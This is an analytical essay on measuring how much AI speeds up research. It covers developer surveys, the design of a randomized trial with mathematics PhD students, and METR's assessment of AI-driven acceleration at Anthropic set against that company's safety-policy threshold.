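The largest claims looked doubtful. Seven people reported a change of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. They may have been more realistic than other respondents or may have overcorrected.

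Respondents seemed to value their AI tools. The median respondent would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep using AI that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had Claude estimate the salaries. An employee's answer also leaves out most of the benefit to the employer.

The 2025 trial is the only study METR knows of that compared survey answers with experimental results for the same people and the same measure. Developers thought a task that would take 100 minutes without AI took them 80 minutes with it, but it actually took 119, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of 119 / 80, or about 1.5. Dividing the survey's figures by 1.5 would reduce the speed-up from 3 times to 2 and the increase in value from 2 times to about 1.3. But there's no good reason to expect the same error from different people using much better tools, so the correction is mainly a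 reminder that an error this large has happened before.

### When AI changes what people do

Even accurate answers about speed could differ from accurate answers about value, because people choose different tasks when they have AI. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand. AI would save time on that task but might add little value to the project, since the researcher wouldn't have built the dashboard without it.

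METR (2026) distinguishes three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster AI makes the work someone would have done without it. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer the work they do now would have taken without AI. Uplift in value is how many times more valuable their output has become.

In METR's example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and making four code changes, each of which takes an hour. AI then cuts a code change to half an hour but doesn't help with documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each activity, so the engineer now produces four documents and eight code changes a day. The original day's work would take 4 + 2 = 6 hours with AI, so uplift on old tasks is 8 / 6, or 1.33. The new day's work would have taken 4 + 8 = 12 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 12 / 8, or 1.5.

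To calculate the uplift in value, we need to know how much the engineer values each combination. METR uses the formula

value = √(documents × code changes),

which gives both kinds of work equal importance and makes more of one worth less without more of the other. Value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.66, an uplift of 1.41. The three measures are close together here, but they separate as AI gets faster. In METR's second example, a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it.

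| | AI makes code changes twice as fast | AI makes code changes five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| A day's work before AI | 4 documents, 4 code changes | 4 documents, 0.8 code changes |
| A day's work with AI | 4 documents, 8 code changes | 4 documents, 4 code changes |
| Uplift on old tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Uplift in value | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Uplift on new tasks | 1.5 | 3 |

In both columns, uplift in value falls between uplift on old tasks and uplift on new tasks. With AI, the engineer could have kept the old mix of tasks and done more of each. Choosing a different mix suggests that the new one was worth at least as much, so uplift in value is at least as large as uplift on old tasks. Without AI, the engineer could have matched the new output by doing the same tasks by hand, but could probably have produced equal value in less time with a different mix, so uplift in value is no larger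 than uplift on new tasks.

This reasoning assumes that people know where AI helps and choose their tasks to produce the most value. The developers in the 2025 trial didn't know where it helped, and METR notes that mistakes like theirs could reverse the order.

In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) give a mathematical version of the model and discuss what they call Cadillac tasks, for which uplift on new tasks is much larger than uplift in value. The dashboard is an example. As AI makes more big projects quick to complete, such tasks could become a larger part of people's work, which would make estimates based on time saved more misleading.

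Other ways of estimating uplift can have the same problem. METR examined 5,305 records of its technical staff working with Claude Code to see whether such records could replace experiments. The records cover tasks that people chose to do with AI, so at best they set an upper limit on the gain. Broad categories of work can hide this selection. If AI translates one paragraph five times as fast, it may speed up the rest of a translator's work much less, because people tend to give AI the paragraphs it handles well.

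The survey's medians were 3 for speed and 1.4 to 2 for value. METR's favoured explanation for the difference is that respondents were thinking of their new tasks when they answered the question about speed. The medians fit that explanation, but the survey didn't ask which tasks respondents had in mind. They may also have found it easier to exaggerate one quantity than the other.

Mathematicians' work is likely to change in the same way once proofs take little effort to produce, so a study of them would have to decide in advance which kind of uplift to measure. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the pseudonymous dynomight (2026) reports feeling about 50% more productive at "doing math" in October, even though AI could often do in minutes what would once have taken hours. AI was good at some parts of the work but still pretty bad at others, and the work also included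 thinking of theorems, writing and reorganizing.

If AI made some steps almost instant and left the others unchanged, a 1.5-fold uplift would mean that those steps used to take about a third of the time, since 1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5. That share is plausible, but the 1.5-fold figure is one person's impression, and an error as large as the one in the 2025 trial would cancel the whole gain.

Dynomight was also still mostly following an old routine and automating parts of it, so the estimate is closest to uplift on old tasks. A routine designed around proofs that are easy to get might produce considerably more uplift. But the essay suggests that if doing mathematics includes understanding it, a person can go only as fast as they can understand the results, however quickly AI supplies the proofs.

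## What a controlled study with mathematics PhD students would need

A randomized trial could replace impressions like dynomight's with a measurement, but nobody appears to have run or announced one with mathematics PhD students. The closest completed trial involved social scientists and had two problems that a mathematics trial would share.

### The nearest completed trial

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that began in March. Anthropic recruited 1,208 quantitative social scientists (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code*), of whom 248 already used coding agents. It picked 400 of the others at random, gave them two free months of its own agent, Claude Code, and surveyed them and a control group over six months. The 400 started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but they did not submit or post significantly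 more papers online, and their work did not score higher on quality.

The researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own produced more research than non-adopters, and an automated grader gave their work higher marks. Without the randomized groups, readers might have taken this as evidence that agents improve research, but productive people may simply adopt new tools sooner.

The lack of extra papers is weak evidence against the agents, though, because six months is a short time to start a project and finish a paper. Being randomly given access also changed people's habits only modestly. Of those who received it, 34% used AI for data cleaning and 42% for analysis, compared with 25% and 35% of the control group. Such a trial measures the effect of offering a tool, which will be small if few people change what they do. Mathematics papers also take a long time to finish, and mathematicians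 in a control group can get AI elsewhere.

### Why PhD students

PhD students have enough training to attempt research problems and already work on real ones. There are more of them than established specialists, and they can more easily give up a week. They are also still learning to do research, so a trial could measure how AI affects that learning as well as their output.

Results from PhD students might not apply to senior mathematicians. AI could help students more, because it can supply background that a professor already has. But it could also waste more of their time, because failed AI proofs tend to be plausible. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) notes that students are often less able than experienced researchers to tell correct reasoning from plausible falsehoods. Senior researchers presumably spend more of their time choosing questions and supervising, so the same speed-up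 on proofs would save them a smaller share of the week.

### What scientists already use AI for

A trial should let students use AI in the ways that matter in practice. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, sorted over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had free access to ChatGPT through an OpenAI programme. (All three work for OpenAI, Liao as a contractor.) Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages, so a trial that let students use AI only to prove a given lemma would miss much of AI's effect.

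Scientists also used ChatGPT to develop ideas. In 36% of their messages about ideas, they asked it to refine one they had, in 35% they supplied a specific question, and in 23% they asked it to propose questions, according to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. Liao said that nobody yet knows how many of the AI's ideas end up in papers. Researchers could find out through a trial that kept the students' conversations.

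In a survey of 251 participants, scientists estimated that their work would take 1.9 times as long without AI. The ratio was 2.83 for writing code, about 2 for developing ideas and 1.35 for research administration. If the ordering is right, a trial built around coding would overstate the gain in conceptual work. But participants were guessing their own speed, there was no comparison group, and everyone in the programme had chosen to join it. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, quoted by 许 (2026) in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, similarly objected that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse.

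The same survey also suggests that a trial should count the time students spend checking and correcting AI output. About 45% of respondents named this as a difficulty, more than named any other problem. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found something similar in a Google survey of over 600 scientists. Respondents thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking. In mathematics, the backlog would consist of proofs that nobody has read. A trial that stopped timing once the student had a proof would leave out much of this work.

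### Thesis problems or a common set

Thesis problems are the most realistic choice because the student cares about the answer and knows which approaches have failed. But no two students have the same problem, so a few easy ones could distort the comparison. Students may also withhold the work they most want AI for, as developers did in METR's second trial. To reduce both risks, each student could submit six steps of planned thesis work, with a time estimate for each, before a random draw decides which three the student may use AI for. The supervisor could confirm that the list includes the hard parts. The analysis would have to count every listed step, even those the student abandons.

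Students are easier to compare if they all work on the same problems, but current models may solve those problems outright. The trial would then measure how quickly students can enter a question into a model. Organizers can easily misjudge whether models will solve a problem. *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026), an essay by a Berkeley graduate student, describes a 2025 meeting at which about 35 mathematicians each brought one or two "research-level" problems for FrontierMath. The models of the time, o3 and o4-mini, solved many of them within 15 minutes. GPT-6 Astra alone proved seven of First Proof's ten problems this October, so most lemmas with short proofs are probably too easy now.

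Discarding every problem that a model can solve would bias the result, because students meet such problems in real research and the time AI saves on them is part of its value. It would be better to draw problems from a fixed source, such as lemmas that supervisors expect to need in the coming year, and have the AI attempt each one without a student. For the problems it solves, the organizers could report how long students take to decide whether its proof is right. For the rest, they could report separately whether a student with AI gets further than either does alone.

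Some tasks should also require students to work out what to prove, or the trial will test only proof work. A student might receive an inequality that holds in several examples and have to find the strongest general version. AI can help with this too. *All Quiet on the AI Front* (2026), an account of an undergraduate research programme in Duluth, mentions a student who used AI to find an example showing that an inequality the student had proved was the best possible.

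### No AI, an older model or a spending cap

Comparing AI with no AI answers the question most people have, but the main threat to the comparison is that students in the no-AI group will use AI anyway. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that about 17% of 268 early-career mathematicians surveyed this autumn were paying $200 a month for the top ChatGPT subscription. Asking students afterwards whether they used AI may not help much. In *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) detected AI writing in 29% of the US science and engineering dissertations filed in 2026, while fewer than 5% disclosed any AI use. The students weren't necessarily hiding it, since few universities had a policy that explicitly covered dissertations, but the gap is too large for a trial to rely on self-reports.

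Supervised rooms and computers without AI would prevent most of this, and students are more likely to accept them for a week than for a year. Ordinary web search would need its AI answers switched off.

Giving the comparison group an older model is more acceptable than making them work without AI. If both models run in the same plain interface, students needn't know which one they have, so their expectations are less likely to affect how hard they work. A small group working on the same problems without AI could provide a rough baseline.

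A spending cap suits a department deciding how much to pay for AI, but it is hard to find a cap that affects results. GPT-6 Astra's ten answers in First Proof's October batch cost $36 in total, so a limit of $5 per problem would barely restrict anyone who used the model sensibly. A pilot could find the amounts at which results start to change, and the trial could then assign students to caps set at several of those amounts.

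Students need practice with the AI beforehand, whatever the comparison. Luca Righetti (METR, 2026) describes a trial of AI assistance in a biology laboratory in which 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although the models could read images, and photographs might have helped with failed experiments. Righetti points out that a trial measures the combination of the model's ability and people's skill at using it. If the students in a mathematics trial aren't trained, researchers could mistake their inexperience for a limit of the AI.

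### Hours, weeks or a year

An experiment that lasts a few hours is cheap and easy to supervise, but insights often take longer. Splitting the hours across a week would at least let students think between sessions.

The best available AI changes during a long trial. Four new leading models came out during the eight weeks of Righetti's biology trial. A mathematics trial could use one model throughout, but that model might be obsolete by the time the results appear. It could instead give students the best model available at each moment and record the dates of the changes. This would be closer to real use but would mix several treatments together. For a trial of a few weeks, a fixed model seems better because the result is easier to interpret.

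A study would need to last a year or more to show effects on papers, new questions and careers. Keeping students away from AI for that long would be hard to justify, but a study could use a lottery that is already planned. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) announced in August that the company would fill the first 10,000 places in its free programme by a draw among eligible applicants. It had received more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 places. Everyone in the draw wanted access, so comparing winners with losers would avoid the self-selection that weakens the usage study. OpenAI would have to give independent researchers the list of applicants so that they could compare the two groups' later preprints.

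The comparison would still have flaws. Losers could pay for ChatGPT or use a rival, and OpenAI planned to open another round of free places on November 23, so the difference in access may have lasted only a few months. OpenAI also awards places to teams of up to five, whose members' results are likely to be similar. If the correlation within a team is 0.2 (an invented figure), a study of teams of five needs

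1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8

times as many people as a study that randomizes individuals. With 10,000 places that may be affordable, depending on how many went to mathematicians.

### What to measure

| Outcome | Main threat | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct lemmas | AI can produce many that are true but useless | The problem's author lists beforehand which steps count |
| Blind-graded progress | Graders may recognize AI prose | All students use the same short format, and graders guess who had AI |
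| Questions posed | Experts disagree about what is interesting | Several experts pick the questions they would give their own students |
| Understanding, in an oral examination | A student may have memorized the AI's explanation | An outside examiner sets a new problem that needs the same idea |

Asking graders to guess which group wrote each answer would show whether the blinding worked. If they were right about half the time, they probably couldn't tell the groups apart. First Proof hid the names of its systems, but graders can still identify a group if its answers have a recognizable style.

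The difficulty of the main outcome matters as much as its type. In the biology trial, 153 novices tried to carry out laboratory procedures, either with AI and the internet or with the internet alone. AI made no significant difference to how many completed the full set of core tasks. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives the success rate without AI as only 6.6%, or about five people. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Results on individual steps were more informative and leaned towards a benefit from AI. Even so, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* puts the effect on a typical task at 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A mathematics trial that counted only complete proofs of hard theorems could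 also have too few successes to detect an effect, so the trial should record intermediate steps from the start.

The experts' choices are only a first estimate of which questions are promising. *All Quiet on the AI Front* reports that some Duluth students succeeded in directions that AI systems had called unpromising. People also misjudge directions in this way, so the organizers could keep every question, including those that nobody chose, and check after two years which ones led to papers.

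Etingof (2026), in *Use of AI in mathematical research*, advises young mathematicians to make the most of AI "in order to know more mathematics". The oral examination comes closest to measuring whether a student has learned more mathematics. Each student should take it twice, in the week of the work and a month later, because a student may be able to repeat an explanation the next day but struggle to use it later.

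### How many students

Suppose the outcome is the time a student takes to reach an agreed step. Times vary by large factors, so it is better to analyse their logarithms. A 1.5-fold speed-up is then a difference of ln 1.5, or about 0.405. Let the standard deviation of log time be 0.8, an invented but plausible figure. A student one standard deviation slower than typical would take e^0.8, or about 2.2, times as long.

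With two separate groups, the number of students needed in each is

n = 2 × 0.8² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.405² ≈ 61.

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the speed-up if it is real. The trial needs 122 students in all.

If each student works on one problem with AI and another without it, differences between fast and slow students partly cancel. Let r be the correlation between one student's two log times. The total number of students is then

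n = 2 × 0.8² × (1 − r) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.405²,

which is about 31 when r is 0.5. The saving is large, but smaller effects still require many more people.

| True speed-up | Two groups, students in each | Both conditions, students in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 302 | 151 |
| 1.5-fold | 61 | 31 |
| 2-fold | 21 | 10 |

The figure of 31 holds only if nothing carries over from one problem to the next. Suppose the true speed-up is 1.5, but students who have AI for their first problem learn something that makes them 1.2 times as fast on their second, which they do without AI. Their apparent speed-up is then 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25. If half the students have AI first, the geometric mean across all students is √(1.5 × 1.25), or about 1.37. Using problems from different topics would reduce the carry-over. Comparing students on their first problem alone would remove it, but would again require 122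 students.

Cheating has a similar effect. If 30% of the no-AI group used AI and gained as much from it as the AI group, the expected difference would shrink to 70% of 0.405, and the trial would need about 125 students per group (61 / 0.7²). The calculations also assume that every student reaches the step. Dropping those who don't would bias the result, so the analysis should treat their times as longer than the limit, and the trial would need extra students to make up for the lost information.

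A trial large enough to detect a speed-up may still measure it imprecisely. If the trial with 61 students per group found a speed-up of 1.5, its 95% interval would run from about 1.13 to 1.99, and anyone using the result in a forecast would need to allow for either end. Detecting a 1.5-fold difference between students' and professors' speed-ups would take about 490 people, four times as many as detecting a single speed-up of that size.

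### A design that could work

A reasonable compromise would be a two-week trial with 122 students. Each student would spend 16 hours a week on a problem from their own broad area, with a new problem in the second week, and a coin toss would decide which week they had AI. If carry-over were a concern, the first week would provide enough data to analyse alone. If carry-over were negligible, combining both weeks would narrow the interval around a speed-up of 1.5 to roughly 1.30–1.73. The organizers should choose the main analysis in advance, because a small carry-over effect is hard to detect. They should also use at least 30 problems, since AI's usefulness may vary as much between problems as between students.

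The students' time would cost about $195,000 at $50 an hour or $586,000 at $150, the two rates METR has paid developers. Grading might be the larger obstacle. First Proof's referees spent about a day and a half on each submission in June, so the trial's 244 submissions would take around 375 expert-days at that rate. The authors' lists of steps should greatly reduce the grading time, and another grader could check a random sample. Lean could check some of the proofs, but requiring students to write in Lean would make the trial a test of formalizing.

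Righetti's experience suggests that finding people to run such a trial would be harder than finding the money. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as some leading biology benchmarks, but it took four people's full attention for more than a year. He warns that trials with experts will be harder still, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define. PhD students would be easier to recruit, but success would still be difficult to define.

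He also proposes running trials about every six months, which would suit mathematics well. Most of the cost is fixed, so a team that kept its problem authors, graders and software could test each generation of models while the results were still useful. He advises recording predictions beforehand too, because the biology result surprised most of the experts and professional forecasters who had tried to predict it. If students and supervisors also predicted the speed-up, comparing their predictions with the measured result would show how far to trust surveys of mathematicians.

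### Training and careers

A trial could harm students in either group. Those without AI might fall behind competitors, and those with it might learn less. Both concerns are stronger this year because many young mathematicians already doubt their prospects.

In the survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs, run by three MIT doctoral students, nearly 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, and more than three quarters said AI's progress had reduced their motivation. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3% expected more difficulty getting an academic post. People worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. The question about staying, as quoted in Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026), asked whether the probability had changed, so a drop from 90% to 80% counts the same as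 a drop from 90% to 10%. DeepTech's headline that seven in ten graduate students are thinking of leaving goes further than the answers to that question support. But the responses came in before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a survey now might well find more pessimism.

More than half of those who used AI in their research said they didn't like using it, and DeepTech attributes much of their spending to fear of falling behind in the race to publish. For someone with that fear, a year without AI could be a serious sacrifice, while two weeks would matter little. Other mathematicians avoid AI altogether, and Chu (2026) calls them "AI vegans" in *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*. Researchers shouldn't pressure them to join a trial, so its results would apply only to students willing to work under either condition.

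The evidence that AI harms training is suggestive but not conclusive. Gross and colleagues compared graduates from the same programme and cohort, and found that those whose dissertations contained AI writing were less likely to go into academic research and more likely to go into industry. Perhaps the graduates who used AI had learned less, but students who already planned to leave academia had less reason to write every page themselves. *All Quiet on the AI Front* advises students to prove things themselves where they can, because an experienced researcher who hands a technical lemma to AI already has the skill that a student would be practising. This advice rests on the judgement of experienced mentors rather than on measurement. The delayed oral examination would test that judgement directly, at least over a month.

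*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted proof learning, used standard protections. An ethics board approved the study, the students consented, and participation was voluntary and didn't affect grades. PhD students need more protection because they depend on one supervisor for funding and references. Supervisors shouldn't learn who took part or how anyone performed, so a trial using thesis problems would need someone else to check the lists of planned work. Students should own any theorem they prove and be free to publish it. In a longer trial, the organizers should be ready to stop early if one group falls clearly behind.

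The researchers should agree in advance on what would count as harm. If students with AI finished 1.5 times as fast as those without it but could solve far fewer related problems a month later, a department might reasonably restrict AI in the first years of a PhD and allow it freely afterwards.

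## Measurements inside AI companies

A two-week trial with students could measure how much AI helps individuals, but not how much faster an organization progresses when all its researchers use AI every day. AI companies are the best place to look for that effect, because their staff get new models before the public does and their records of experiments, computing and code go back years. But the companies have strong commercial reasons to keep those records private.

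### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published the most detailed outside study so far, an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, headcount, AI use and the computing power used to train models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

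METR got more access than it had expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what the access covered, which includes training metrics, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts of a future model's results. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try unreleased models. Anthropic did supply the dates when models became available to most of its employees. These dates matter because a model can help build its successor long before its public release, or even if it is never released.

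Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. AP (2026) summarized this as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out that the estimate covered only well-specified tasks.

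### The index behind the estimate

The public evidence comes mainly from the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. An index of this kind assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's ability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

The number *a* determines how sharply scores rise with ability. If *a* is 1, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark takes one unit of ability, and so does going from 90% to 96%. Fitting the formula to many models and benchmarks at once gives each model a single ability score, even if no two models took exactly the same tests. Anthropic includes some internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's public ones, as *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explains.

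METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. With other reasonable analysis choices, especially about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. For example, if the last few questions in a benchmark are much harder than assumed, going from 90% to 96% is a bigger advance than it seems. METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the wider range is a better guide to how much the index can show.

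The start date of the faster period can matter even more. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives figures from Anthropic's own analysis this spring. If the trend changed with Opus 4.5, growth rose 1.86-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it changed with Opus 4.6, growth rose 4.28-fold, from 15.7 to 67.4. The second estimate depends almost entirely on Claude Mythos Preview, which came out two months after Opus 4.6 and scored about 8 points higher, while the old trend would have added fewer than 3 points over those two months.

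A one-time jump from a single strong model can also look like a lasting acceleration. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year and one model adds an extra 6. That year's gain is 21 points, or 1.4 times the usual, but the next year's gain is 15 again. METR's data on newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a one-time jump. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate that excluded those models was about 1.7. Both may have happened. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits quite well.

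When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold. METR suggests that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Brinsa also mentions that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could exaggerate the later increase. A company that is catching up can improve faster than the field as a whole, partly by adopting methods that others have already shown to work.

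Even a perfect index of this kind would be a poor measure of conceptual research. It measures how well Anthropic's models do on tasks with clear answers, regardless of what kind of work improved the models. If AI wrote all the code while people did all the thinking, the index might still rise 1.9 times as fast. It might also miss a large gain in conceptual work that didn't improve benchmark scores, such as a better argument about whether a model is safe.

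### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. This is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

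The 80% also means that AI's own contribution was less than a doubling. Suppose Anthropic's pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI the pace would have risen to 1.2 times its old level, so AI multiplied it by

2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.67.

Splitting the doubling on a logarithmic scale instead gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Both figures compare October 2026 with a period when Anthropic already used AI, so the effect compared with having no AI could be larger.

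Employees' own estimates of their speedup were much higher. In informal polls on the company's chat system, they said the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up, and even if the estimate were accurate, it would apply to employees' own tasks rather than the company's progress. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for it to run.

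One researcher's account shows how AI's help with coding can also change research decisions. Coding an idea used to take a day or two, so researchers left some experiments undone. With AI they tried many more. A researcher who can quickly test ten ideas has less need to know in advance which one is best, but only where an experiment can settle the matter. In philosophy, or in alignment research that nobody can test yet, researchers have to read and judge each additional idea.

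A test before Mythos Preview's release provides some direct evidence about judgement. METR gave the model an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. METR estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to come up with, implement and test those insights. But the model had poor judgement about which ideas were good, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. Mythos Preview is no longer one of the strongest models, but newer ones have made similar mistakes in other tests.

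### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic has its own reason to measure acceleration. Its safety policy includes an early-warning threshold at which AI has doubled the pace of the company's AI progress. A company that developed models twice as fast would have half as long to study each advance before the next, though a model that crosses the threshold isn't necessarily dangerous.

Anthropic's evidence was weak at first. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the relevant section of the company's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It thought Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them. METR also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could do all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes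 that the report relied heavily on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

In its August report, which covered February to July, Anthropic said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged and that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but it was less sure of the rating and its best task-based tests had saturated, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). As tests of what models can do become less informative, the company has to rely more on estimates of how fast its research is progressing, which are harder to make.

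METR also read a private version of the report. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from that version's data that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

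In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, writing in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that the threshold appears to have been crossed, judging by METR's report and Anthropic's policy.

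The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because nobody can measure acceleration precisely enough to distinguish 1.9 from 2.1. Suppose a company's best estimate is 1.95, with a 95% range from about 1.3 to 3. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 45% chance that the true figure is above 2. Reporting that probability would be more useful than reporting only whether the best estimate is above 2.

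The choice of baseline could also determine whether AI's total effect reaches 2. If AI has made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast since the earlier period, and had already made it about 1.2 times as fast in that period, the total effect compared with no AI is about 2. Nobody has published a good measurement of that earlier effect, and METR's trial in early 2025 found that AI slowed experienced developers down.

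### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

Another way to estimate acceleration starts from what the researchers produce. Kwa asks how much more research Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code since 2021–2024 implies. He uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula that multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

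Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and other work includes thinking, writing and running experiments. If AI multiplies code by eight and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^β. With half the time on each, that is

√8 ≈ 2.83.

This is the formula METR used for its engineer who writes documents and code.

Kwa chose β = 0.5 because it was about the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. The result depends heavily on this choice. If coding took a quarter of the time, the uplift would be 8^0.25, or 1.68. For someone who mainly does conceptual work and spends a tenth of their time coding, it would be only 1.23, even with eight times the code. The average uplift at a company full of engineers is therefore a poor estimate of the uplift for its most conceptual researchers.

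The answer also changes if other work is a strict bottleneck, so that each piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If AI made coding instant, researchers could spend all their time on other work instead of half of it, so the amount of research they do and the code they need could at most double. An eightfold increase in code would be impossible if researchers wrote only the code they needed, and Kwa takes this as evidence against a strict bottleneck.

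The researchers may instead have written code they didn't need. With a strict bottleneck, at least three quarters of the code would be surplus, and the uplift would be at most 2. If researchers still spent half their time coding, they would get no more of the other work done, and the uplift would be 1. The code count alone can't distinguish this case from one in which all the code is valuable.

Kwa also considers cases in between, using a more general formula. Its elasticity of substitution is higher when one kind of work can more easily replace the other, and equals 1 in the Cobb-Douglas function.

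| Elasticity | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114-fold | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2-fold | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes because researchers produce eight times as much code in every case. If code is a poor substitute for other work, they must have become extremely fast at coding, which frees most of their time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they must have moved much of their time into coding, so the speed-up per hour is smaller. Anthropic could narrow the possibilities by measuring how its researchers now divide their time.

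These results assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers who worked both with and without AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines with it, though the tools they used are now old. If Anthropic's code had become 1.83 times as wordy, the eightfold increase would really be about 4.4-fold, and the uplift about 2.1. Some of the extra code may also go into low-value "Cadillac tasks", such as a diagram of how the parts of a project depend on one another. If the code were 1.5 times as wordy and half of the remaining increased output were nearly worthless, the increase would be 2.7-fold and the uplift 1.6.

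AI probably also helps more with low-stakes code than with code that needs careful review. Allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66. But he also assumes that AI helps only with code. If it made other work 1.3 times as fast, the Cobb-Douglas estimate would rise to 3.22. His overall guess is about 2.5, but he notes that others at METR disagree. The guess seems reasonable for engineers, but it depends too much on the value of the extra code for 2 to be a firm minimum.

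Researcher uplift isn't the quantity in Anthropic's threshold, because progress also depends on compute. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

overall speed-up = researcher uplift^0.55 × growth in compute^0.45

With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 makes progress 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace would require an uplift of about 3.5. The 1.77 figure is close to the range of 1.67 to 1.74 implied by METR's assessment, but the agreement only modestly supports either estimate, because they use different baselines and the exponents are rough guesses.

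### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

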